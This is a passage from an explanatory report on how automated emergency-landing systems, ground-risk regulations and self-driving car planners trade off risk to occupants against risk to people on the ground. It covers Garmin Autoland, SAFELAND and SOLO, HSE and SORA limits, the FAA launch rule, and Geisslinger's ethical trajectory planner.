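| Terrain, known obstacles, prohibited airspace | Avoids them |
| Satellite-guided approach to the runway | Required, according to the FAA. The UK notice calls airports without one "unlikely" choices |
| Runway length | A minimum for each aircraft type, with a preference for more |
| Weather | Avoids severe weather, with tolerances that vary by aircraft |
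| Control tower | Prefers airports that have one |
| More than 15 million passengers a year | Unlikely to choose the airport |
| Government airfields | Unlikely to choose them |
| Runway closures | Recent software rejects airports with a clear closure notice, but older software may miss closures |
| Restricted and danger areas, national borders | Does not avoid them |
| Other aircraft, people or equipment on the runway | Does not detect them |

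Some of these limits are flexible. Piper set 5,000 feet as the ideal minimum runway length for its M600 but accepts 4,500 feet if there is no other choice. An aircraft already in rain heavier than its normal limit will continue through it, while still steering around heavy rain further ahead. Manufacturers can also change how long Autoland waits before some automatic activations, how the aircraft turns during an emergency descent, where it levels off, and how high it may climb in search of an airport.

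Garmin settled the weights by having its test pilots review the software's choices until the pilots agreed they would have made the same ones. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* describes engineers who began by asking how pilots choose. The developers of ACAS X tuned its penalties in much the same way.

The clearest sign that the criteria take people outside the aircraft into account is how they treat large airports. Garmin's engineers said that Autoland avoids the busiest airports because of their congested airspace, unless no other airport is suitable. Franklin (2021) adds in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, that it normally picks a smaller airport nearby. Large airports tend to have long runways and well-staffed fire crews, so the people on board may give up a little safety to spare everyone else disruption and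 risk. How much they give up depends on a weight that the manufacturer sets.

None of these accounts lists how many people live under the route as a criterion. This omission matters less for Autoland than for some other systems, because Autoland flies aircraft that still work. Franklin warns that Autoland may fail if the aircraft has mechanical trouble or runs out of fuel.

The software also has no procedure for landing away from an airport. If it finds no suitable airport, it flies on or climbs while it keeps searching, and broadcasts that it is doing this. If it loses its satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

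Autoland also cannot avoid other aircraft. Both the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority report that it does not respond to TCAS, although IFATCA's paper claims that it can. According to the British notice, if TCAS directs both aircraft to manoeuvre and the one under Autoland does nothing, the other crew's advisory may reverse. ACAS X's designers penalised such reversals heavily.

### The landing near Denver

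On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. In Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the plane suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

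Both pilots were conscious and could have switched Autoland off. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they left it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. He also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the Garmin systems. The pilots watched how Autoland performed and were ready to take over. Townsley described what amounts to a strict priority, saying they were "prioritizing life and a safe outcome over all other factors".

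That priority caused problems for other people. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation", which was untrue, but its standard messages have no wording for a conscious crew that leaves it switched on. A nearby pilot heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently wearing an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The tower controller, evidently unaware of this, described the King Air as having no radio. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reconstructs what followed from recordings. Controllers kept other aircraft out of the surrounding airspace while the King Air was still about 25 nautical miles from the airport. It circled down, landed and stopped on the runway. Controllers then told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes. Nobody needed medical treatment.

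Franklin's article advises against using Autoland when the pilot is fully capable of landing. It is debatable whether that describes two pilots wearing masks, in icing cloud, with a fault they could not explain. They had good reason to avoid adding to their workload, but the system's design gave them a poor choice because they could not let it keep flying while they corrected its message to controllers.

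The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* later reported that the FAA was investigating and that nobody had given a cause for the loss of pressure. The explanation of the crew's decision therefore comes only from the operator and has not been confirmed. The landing shows that Autoland can complete its whole sequence outside a test, but one success with two pilots ready to intervene adds little evidence of reliability to the 800 test flights that Garmin had completed in the Piper by spring 2019.

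### When the crew does not respond

Airliners have a more limited form of automatic rescue. IFATCA's paper describes the automatic emergency descent on the Airbus A350. If the cabin loses pressure and the crew do not react within 15 seconds of the alert, the autopilot begins a rapid descent. The wait is short because people at cruising altitude often lose useful consciousness within a minute. The autopilot levels off at about 10,000 feet, or higher if the terrain requires it, and the system sets the emergency transponder code. Depending on the autopilot's mode, the aircraft either keeps its heading or moves about three nautical miles to the right of its planned route, but the system does not choose an airport.

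European researchers are studying what should happen if the pilots are incapacitated and none of them recovers. Interest in single-pilot airliners has made the question more pressing, because there would be no second pilot to land the plane. *Toward single pilot operations*, by Martins, Lieb and colleagues, cites an Australian study that found one pilot incapacitation in roughly every 34,000 flights.

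Martins and colleagues' SAFELAND concept leaves the choice of airport to a person. Software in the aircraft detects that the pilot is incapacitated, disables the cockpit controls and keeps flying the last cleared route. An operator on the ground tries to reach the pilot by radio, to rule out a false alarm, and then takes command. The aircraft's software lists suitable airports based on their facilities, the weather and the airline's operations. A second ground operator, who has no other aircraft to watch, picks one with help from controllers, and the software flies the landing. The software can reject a command that exceeds the aircraft's performance limits. The concept depends on a data link that never drops out, which Yi's air taxi in the storm did not have.

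The research team also considered a version in which controllers would help the ground operator control the aircraft. Outside experts liked that version least, partly because they doubted controllers could take on the extra work.

Two later projects under SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, continue this work. SOLO, which Airbus coordinates, covers airliners whose only pilot is incapacitated. RESPONSE also covers partial incapacitation and flights where both pilots are incapacitated. IFATCA sits on both advisory boards.

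### What worries controllers

IFATCA supports automatic emergency systems and expects them to save lives. But it is concerned that controllers have to clear a path for an aircraft that chooses its own route and cannot follow instructions. This adds to their workload in an emergency and raises the risk that other aircraft will come too close together.

At 250 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in the 25 seconds before Autoland turns, which is less than the distance controllers usually keep between aircraft. In SOLO's trials, the aircraft first followed a "common segment", apparently a stretch of route that controllers already expected, for seven minutes if the emergency began in cruise and three minutes if it began near the destination. This gives controllers far more warning, but a sick pilot waits longer for help. Even so, controllers' representatives on SOLO's advisory board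 favoured whichever was faster, the published route or a direct one, because the aircraft disrupts traffic for as long as it stays in the air.

A warning also has to reach the right person. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has no standard message for an aircraft under automatic emergency control. After its first calls, Autoland mostly uses the emergency frequency until it nears the airport, but IFATCA notes that controllers in many sectors cannot monitor that frequency or are not required to. SOLO's managers had not considered letting controllers ask for a message to be repeated, but they replied that the aircraft repeats its announcements anyway.

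Manufacturers have also made different choices. When the cabin loses pressure, Dassault's system for its Falcon jets and Garmin's default setting turn the aircraft 90 degrees left, while the Airbus system flies straight on or moves to the right. A controller who does not know which system is on board cannot predict the turn. IFATCA wants these systems to follow the procedures that ICAO already sets for human crews in each region. It also argues that controllers should not be liable for a conflict that an unfamiliar system causes. The SOLO meetings had not settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft clear.

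These are strong reasons to standardise the warnings and the first few minutes of flight, but weaker reasons to make the aircraft wait for a person's approval. As Franklin points out, without such a system the aircraft would fly on uncontrolled, or follow its programmed route until the fuel ran out, and controllers might not know anything was wrong. An aircraft that announces its runway and arrival time is easier to plan around. Waiting makes more sense where a ground operator can take command, as in SAFELAND, and the aircraft can stay in the air long enough, which it cannot do if its engines have failed.

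### Scoring sites for an aircraft without engines

Airliners that lose all thrust often cannot reach an airport. *A Fuzzy-based Site Selection Framework for Emergency Landings of Commercial Aircraft* lists ten such accidents between 1980 and 2020, six of which ended away from an airport, including in a cornfield and the Hudson River. In the paper, Rahman, Zammit and Gauci of the University of Malta present a method that ranks the sites within gliding range and shows the ranking to the crew. It lists airports separately from other sites because they expect pilots always to prefer an airport. They have published inputs and results only for airports.

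The method uses fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can belong partly to two categories. Rahman and colleagues call a population density low if it is under 15,000 people per square kilometre, medium between 10,000 and 30,000, and high above 25,000. A density of 27,000 might count as 60% medium and 40% high. Rules then combine the categories. Under one rule, the risk in the descent is medium if the clearance above terrain is medium and thunderstorms are far away. The software weights each rule by how fully its conditions hold, then turns the combined result into a risk score.

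There are 1,495 rules, which the team wrote after discussions with airline pilots. They produce four scores:

- **Descent:** terrain and thunderstorms.
- **Approach**, below 5,000 feet: the same two factors, plus population density, visibility and cloud.
- **Landing:** the runway, wind, distance, airport facilities and nearby hospitals.
- **General:** the turn needed to line up with the runway, the aircraft's weight and the number of people on board.

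A final set of rules combines these into an overall score. The score accounts for people on the ground through population density along the approach rather than expected deaths.

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on one invented emergency, in which an Airbus A320 with 140 people on board loses both engines at 35,000 feet with four runways in range. They then asked an airline captain with more than 20 years' experience to rank the runways without seeing the method's results.

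| | Runway 1 | Runway 2 | Runway 3 | Runway 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per km² on approach | 27,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Turn needed | 45° | 0° | 90° | 130° |
| Descent risk | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Approach risk | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Landing risk | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| General risk | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall risk | 0.602 | 0.681 | 0.686 | 0.663 |
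| Method's ranking | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Captain's ranking | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Both the method and the captain chose Runway 1, which has the most people under its approach. Runway 4's approach has the same terrain clearance, distance from storms, visibility and cloud, so population density alone accounts for the gap between their approach scores, 0.63 and 0.29. Runway 4 scores better on approach and landing. It scores worse only in the general group, because it requires a sharper turn, and in the overall score that turn outweighed its other advantages.

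This ranking may be right, because a sharp turn without engines could make the aircraft crash short of the runway, which would also endanger people below. But the method estimates neither the chance of such a crash nor the number of people it would kill, so nobody can check the trade-off against those figures. The captain ranked population last among the five approach factors and did not consider it critical if the aircraft could follow the standard approach path. His agreement shows that the method can reproduce a pilot's first two choices in one case, but not that those choices minimise deaths.

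The "low" density category covers anything below 10,000 people per square kilometre. Greater London averages fewer than 6,000, so an approach over ordinary London suburbs would score the same as one over empty fields. The Washington planner, by contrast, counts time over populated areas.

NASA's Safe2Ditch, software for small drones, can choose landing sites other than runways. When a drone is failing, the software picks from a stored set of sites to keep the drone away from people and property. A camera checks the site during the descent, and the drone can divert if someone is there. Because nobody is on board, a late diversion risks only the drone, unless it comes down on someone else. An air taxi that did the same would increase the risk to its passengers to protect a person on the ground.

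## How limits on risk to people on the ground are set

When emergency landing software accounts for people on the ground at all, it mostly treats them as a population density to avoid. Regulators deciding whether a drone, airliner or rocket may fly often go further and estimate how many people on the ground it would kill or injure, then compare the result with a numerical limit. Most of these limits began as a comparison with a risk people already lived with.

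### The standard estimate

Expected deaths on the ground are the product of four numbers:

deaths per flight hour = crash rate × area hit × population density × probability of death if hit

A drone that has gone out of control can hit an area much larger than itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's draft *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* (2023) define this area as all the ground where the drone would probably strike a standing person.

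A hypothetical delivery service's drones crash once every million flight hours. Each crash strikes 100 square metres, or 0.0001 square kilometres, in a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, so it hits 0.5 people on average. If half of the people hit die, the average is 0.25 deaths per crash, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour.

The service flies 100,000 hours a year over 50,000 people, so its expected deaths are 0.025 a year, or one every 40 years on average. Spread evenly, the risk to each resident is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in two million. The estimate assumes that where drones crash is unrelated to where people are. The true risk is lower if software steers a failing drone towards an empty field, and higher if the route passes over a busy market.

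Suppose the law sets an individual limit of one in a million a year and a collective limit of 0.01 deaths a year. The service meets the individual limit but, at 0.025 expected deaths a year, exceeds the collective one. If it opened in nine more districts like this one, its expected deaths would rise to 0.25 a year, but no resident's individual risk would change. Individual risk can also rise while expected deaths stay the same. If the service flew all its hours over the same 2,500 people, at the same density, each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the individual limit.

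An individual limit encourages an operator to spread its flights out. A collective limit encourages it to fly where few people live, even if those few bear more of the risk. A limit per flight hour also favours thinly populated routes, but it does not cap the total risk per year, because it stays the same however many hours the service flies.

### How much risk is too much

Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial risk, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out general limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE considers a risk below 1 in 1 million broadly acceptable and rarely asks for further precautions. Between these limits, an operator must keep the risk as low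 as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of each further precaution against the risk it removes.

The framework combines two moral criteria. HSE's equity criterion holds that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Below that limit, the main test is the utility criterion, which compares costs with benefits. HSE thinks each criterion is flawed when used alone, because equity limits can rest on unrealistic worst cases and comparing costs with benefits puts no limit on the risk to any one person.

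HSE justifies the lower limit of one in a million on the grounds that people accept similar risks from gas and electricity, and that it is tiny compared with the background risk of death from all causes, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. The upper limits come from HSE's earlier work on nuclear power stations. They reflect international agreements and suit the activities that are hardest to control, so most British industries keep risks well below them. In that work, HSE wrote that the same limits need not apply to every industry.

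HSE proposes a limit of one in 5,000 a year on the risk of an accident that could kill 50 people or more. The figure came from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements just tolerable. HSE therefore based a general limit on a political decision about one place, and it warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites.

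The invented drone service would pass all these tests. Its individual risk is below one in a million, and none of its drones could plausibly kill 50 people at once. Only the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions could require it to reduce its expected 0.025 deaths a year. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. At that value, a precaution that prevented all of the service's expected deaths would be worth about £25,000 a year, although HSE allows higher values for risks that people especially dislike.

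### Homes at the end of the runway

The UK government applies similar reasoning to land near airports. The Department for Transport's *Control of development in airport public safety zones* (2021) restricts building at the ends of runways, where crashes on take-off and landing are concentrated. Its principle is to reduce individual risk to a tolerable level regardless of cost, then to reduce it further only if the benefits exceed the costs.

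Ministers adopted a numerical basis for the zones in 1998, after a public consultation. The zones would cover land where the yearly risk of death from an aircraft accident was 1 in 100,000 or more, according to Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament. HSE uses the same threshold when it advises against new housing near chemical plants. Existing buildings would have to be removed only where the risk reached 1 in 10,000 (Hansard, 1998), because emptying a street costs more than refusing permission for a new house.

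Until recently, the air traffic company NATS modelled these two risk contours separately for each airport, using forecasts of traffic over the next 15 years. In November 2020 the Civil Aviation Authority proposed replacing the models with one standard shape, according to Rushmoor Borough Council (2022), the planning authority for Farnborough. The current zones are long triangles that start at the landing threshold and taper away from the runway. The inner zone extends 500 metres. The outer zone extends 1,000 metres, or 1,500 metres at airports with more than 45,000 commercial flights a year. Airports with 18,000 flights or fewer have no zones.

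In the inner triangle, the Department for Transport wants every home and all-day workplace emptied. It expects the airport to offer to buy them, keep the offer open indefinitely, and demolish what it buys. In the outer triangle, existing homes stay, but councils should refuse most new ones. They may allow allotments and golf courses but not playgrounds or clubhouses. Planners also have to consider how many people a new road would expose, as well as the risk to each person. Each driver on a motorway spends only moments in the zone, but a six-lane motorway holds about as many people per square kilometre, averaged over a day, as a housing estate.

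Anyone with a map can check a triangle, which was not true of the modelled contours. But the triangle is a less precise measure of risk. An airport with 450,000 flights a year has the same zones as one with 50,000, although a resident in the same position at the busier airport would face about nine times the yearly risk if the aircraft and accident rates were similar. The department plans to review the policy every ten years, using the latest accident data.

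### Limits for drones

European regulators assess medium-risk drone flights using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, develops SORA with help from industry. EASA's *Summary of changes for external consultation* (2023) names two people who led work on the main text of version 2.5, one from the Swiss regulator and one from Wing, a drone delivery company.

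The EU adopted this version in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA explains that drones should pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aviation does, and it treats that existing risk as socially acceptable. The target does not cover people who have knowingly agreed to take part in the operation, and the method does not apply to drones that carry people.

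An operator looks up a ground risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, so it does not have to calculate expected deaths directly. In the table reproduced in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, a drone up to three metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second, is in class 3 over countryside with fewer than five people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in density adds one class, up to class 7 for fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre. According to *SORA risk assessment*, from the Finnish regulator Traficom, a precaution that cuts the risk by about 90% lowers the class by one. If the final class is still above 7, the operation needs the fuller process of certification.

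The final class, together with the risk of hitting other aircraft, determines an assurance level from I to VI. The higher the level, the more evidence of reliability the operator must provide. According to *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, regulators assume that a level II operation loses control less than once in 100 flight hours, and each higher level divides that rate by ten. This works the standard estimate backwards. At one loss of control per 100 hours, the operation meets the target only if no more than one in 10,000 such events kills someone. At level VI, with one loss of control per million hours, it would meet the target even if each event killed one person on average.

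Choosing which population density to use also involves a judgement about whom to protect. If a route crosses nine kilometres of farmland with 50 people per square kilometre and one kilometre of town with 5,000, the average density is 545. That average understates the risk to people in the town, who are no safer because the rest of the route is sparsely populated. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* explains that operators have tended to use the average. JARUS considers averaging more suitable for crewed aviation, where the passengers are at risk throughout the flight.

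### One in a billion

Aircraft that carry people go through certification instead. For large aeroplanes, the best-known target is for each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines such a condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It also traces this target to British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s.

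The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. Because adding up every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one failure in a billion flight hours. If a modern aircraft had 1,000 ways to fail catastrophically, each exactly at that limit, the total would be one failure per million flight hours, ten times what the regulators intended.

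The FAA has kept the number because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable, but it denies that the number is a goal for the accident rate. Designers must show separately that no single failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely. A calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The target mainly protects the people on board. The FAA asks designers to consider others "where relevant", but its examples are mechanics and ground crew near a parked or taxiing aircraft, not residents under a flight path. The target also concerns failures. A landing system that works as designed and chooses a route over houses has not failed in this sense, so the target cannot be used to judge whether the choice was right.

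### Low flight over cities

Residents have still benefited, because an airliner that reaches its runway does not crash into people on the ground. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, mainly NASA researchers, agree in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (2023) that preventing the loss of the aircraft has dealt with most of the risk to both passengers and people below. They do not expect this to be enough for air taxis, which may fly low over the densest parts of cities, with hundreds or thousands in the air at once. Parts may drop off, low-flying aircraft may hit buildings, and an aircraft in trouble will have few good places to land.

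Dropped parts could kill more people than crashes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose air taxis crash once every 100 million flight hours over a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre. If each crash covers 500 square metres and kills half the people in that area, it causes 2.5 deaths on average, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. Suppose also that an air taxi loses a part once every 100,000 flight hours but always lands safely, and that the part covers one square metre and kills half the people it hits. Dropped parts would then cause 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour, twice as many as crashes, and a limit on lost aircraft would not count them.

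Where there is little open ground, the passengers' best chance of survival may be to land on an occupied street, which would endanger the people there.

### Destroying a rocket to protect people below

Protecting people on the ground from an uncrewed rocket can require destroying it. The US launch rule, Part 450, sets risk limits that the operator must meet before lift-off. The limits in the eCFR apply to each launch and are measured in casualties, which include serious injuries as well as deaths.

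| Who or what is protected | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, except people in aircraft | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Workers at neighbouring launch operations as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1-in-1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one neighbouring worker | 1-in-100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| An aircraft | 1-in-1,000,000 chance of a hit by dangerous debris |
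| A critical asset, other than a payload | 1-in-1,000 chance of losing its function |

The FAA sets these limits. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations had a collective limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. These add up to 90 in a million, close to the present limit of 100 in a million, but one hazard may now account for the whole limit. In 2014 the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the present collective and individual limits for the public. It wanted the yearly collective risk from launches to be a third of the risk that conventional aviation poses to people on the ground. But the FAA's limits apply to each launch separately. Someone exposed to 100 launches a year, each at the individual limit, would face a yearly casualty risk of about 1 in 10,000.

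A launch can meet the collective limit simply because failure is unlikely, so Part 450 also sets a threshold of 0.001 for conditional expected casualties, the number expected if the rocket does fail. Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of a failure that would cause 0.005 expected casualties. The expected casualties before launch are 0.00005, which is within the collective limit, but the conditional figure of 0.005 exceeds the threshold. The operator must then be able to abort the flight or satisfy the FAA that the rocket is reliable enough.

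A flight safety system carries out the abort. The FAA has defined this as either deliberately breaking the vehicle up or ending the flight without destroying it, for example by shutting off thrust. People on the ground may send the command, or software on the rocket may act by itself. In both cases, the operator draws up flight safety limits before launch, and the system compares them with the rocket's position and condition during the flight. It must abort in three situations:

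- valid data show that the rocket has broken a limit;
- the rocket is approaching a state that could disable the safety system, and flying on could break a limit;
- tracking data are no longer valid, and flying on could break a limit.

The limits must stop a rocket that can no longer achieve a useful mission from adding to the risk to people on the ground. They must normally also prevent any reasonably foreseeable failure off the planned path from causing more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties. They must also allow for the delay between a violation and the abort. For example, if a rocket veers towards a coastal town and the system needs three seconds to act, the limit must lie more than three seconds short of the point where debris would reach the first houses.

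Destroying the rocket can be more dangerous than letting it fly on. If it is already over the town, breaking it up could drop debris there, while a few more seconds of flight might carry it out to sea. Part 450 therefore requires limits designed to avoid any abort that would raise the collective risk compared with continued flight.

Of the limits described here, conditional limits come closest to specifying what a machine should do in an emergency. The others average rare crashes over many hours or years, which is little help once an engine has failed. But a conditional limit written for rockets can't simply be applied to air taxis, because air taxis carry passengers. Aborting an uncrewed rocket destroys only the vehicle and its payload. In the earlier invented case, a limit on expected deaths on the ground left the river as the taxi's only option, at six times the risk to its passengers.

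### Judgements behind the numbers

All these limits contain value judgements that their precision can hide. HSE acknowledges that its boundaries come from deliberation and negotiation and reflect what the parties value. EASA's comparison with crewed aviation assumes that people who live with an existing risk have accepted it, and that they should accept an equal additional risk from drones, whether or not they benefit. The unit may matter as much as the number, since a limit per flight hour or per launch lets yearly casualties grow with traffic. Users can also forget the qualifications attached to a limit. HSE describes the figures in its document as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* how widely industry uses that document.

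These reasons justify arguing about the limits but not dropping them, because the software would still need some way to trade one risk against another. A resident can read HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, see the reasons for it, and object, which is impossible with Lepird's unnamed metrics or Autoland's unpublished weights. Fixed limits also let manufacturers plan years ahead and make it harder for an operator to relax the standard when a particular flight would fail it.

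It is hard to check that an aircraft meets a limit. Nobody can confirm the catastrophic-failure target by counting accidents, because a thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. For a new air taxi, even the crash rate in the standard estimate is a prediction. Regulators can partly address this problem by publishing the inputs as well as the limit, so that others can repeat the calculation with a higher crash rate or a more crowded street.

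Even stable risk limits can change. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee has recommended that the agency review its launch risk criteria and redefine its protection against high-consequence events. Because the rule's figures are public, people who comment on launches or flight paths can also argue for different ones.

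## How road-vehicle software divides risk between occupants and others

A self-driving car shifts risk between people even when nothing has gone wrong. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patented design for a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To keep total risk low, the car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked. Researchers have published such rules for cars, with formulas and test results, in more detail than Autoland's makers have published theirs.

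### Scoring a path by probability and harm

One of the most detailed came from the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out a planner meant to spread risk fairly, and the journal Nature Machine Intelligence published it in 2023. At each time step the planner generates many possible paths. For each path it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected and to the car itself:

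R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). A neural network supplies p by predicting where other road users will go. H depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. If road users A and B collide, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, A's speed changes by

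Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

and A's harm is

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The team fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that H tracks the probability of a serious injury or worse. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist whose combined weight with the bicycle is 100 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6, so almost all the harm falls on the cyclist.

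The formula deliberately leaves out age and sex. Goodall cites evidence that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. A planner that used this fact would predict harm more accurately, but it would also steer towards younger people because they are more likely to survive.

The planner then sorts the paths into four levels. The lowest holds paths the car can't physically drive, the second holds paths that lead to a collision, the third holds paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the top holds valid paths. The car always takes a path from the highest level available. Among valid paths, it weighs risk against progress and comfort, but if no path is valid, it considers only risk. The maximum is therefore less strict than the limits on rocket launches, because the car may exceed it when no path is valid. Geisslinger and colleagues did not propose a value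 for the maximum.

### Four terms for dividing the risk

The risk part of the score combines four terms, as Geisslinger and colleagues give it:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the total risk to all n road users, divided by n.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them, so it is low when everyone's risk is similar.
- J_M is the largest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It ignores how likely that harm is.
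- J_R adds up r × R for each road user, where r, between 0 and 1, measures that person's responsibility for the danger.

J_M is based on the philosopher John Rawls's argument that arrangements should be judged by how they treat the worst-off. Because J_M leaves out probability, it can be hundreds of times larger than the other terms, and γ shrinks it. For example, γ = 10 reduces a harm of 0.5 to about 0.001. Equal weights therefore don't give the terms equal influence, because influence also depends on γ.

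J_R reduces the weight given to the risk of people who cause the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. Drivers of heavy vehicles also get a small responsibility value, r, however they drive. Geisslinger and colleagues say that this discount never makes the software favor raising a responsible person's risk for no benefit, but the printed formula does not guarantee that. It divides J_B by the number of road users but does not do the same for J_R. With four road users, anyone with an r above 0.25 therefore contributes a negative amount to these two terms, so raising that person's risk would improve this part of the score. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would fix this, and the team may have intended that.

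A hypothetical choice between two paths shows the effect of the weights. Both paths have the same worst possible harm, and nobody has broken a rule.

| Path | Risk to the car's occupants | Risk to a cyclist | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 2 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 | 7 | 10 |
| Closer to a truck | 11 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 3 |

When total risk and equality have equal weight, the planner drives closer to the truck. It drives closer to the cyclist if the weight on equality is less than about 0.36 times the weight on total risk.

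The 2022 paper used equal weights only as an example and left the real ones to a future "social consensus". Geisslinger (2024), in his doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, took the weights from a survey of 247 people, who each answered nine questions. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. These would move the car in the example closer to the cyclist. Individual answers varied widely, especially on the worst-off, and no single combination of weights dominated. The three principles could account for all nine answers of about 81% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. This result supports the choice of principles more than it supports the average weights.

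### Who was hurt in the simulations

Both works tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations, some recorded from real traffic and others invented to be dangerous. The other road users follow fixed paths regardless of what the car does, so the team could not test the responsibility term. The thesis adds up the harm from all simulated collisions for planners that differ only in how they treat risk. The mixed planner uses the survey weights, the selfish one minimises only the car's own risk, and the baseline ignores risk.

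| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixed | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

In these simulations, the mixed planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to the automated car's occupants rose by 0.51, and harm to other road users, mainly people in other vehicles, rose by about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23 (the third column minus the fourth). Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated car, which leaves out the larger increase for other road users.

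The planner that used only the equality principle protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but it did little for other road users as a whole and raised the harm to the car by more than half compared with minimising total risk. The planner that used only the worst-off rule did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner, presumably because it gives priority to severe but improbable collisions. Minimising total risk alone gave nearly the same results as the mixture, so on these figures most of the benefit came from counting everyone's risk, and the added principles changed little.

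The numbers come from few accidents, in scenarios much more dangerous than ordinary driving, so small differences such as 1.50 versus 1.58 may mean nothing. Geisslinger also found that the selfish and mixed planners drove almost identical paths in any one scenario and differed visibly only over many, so someone watching a single car could not tell which rule it followed.

### What later work changed

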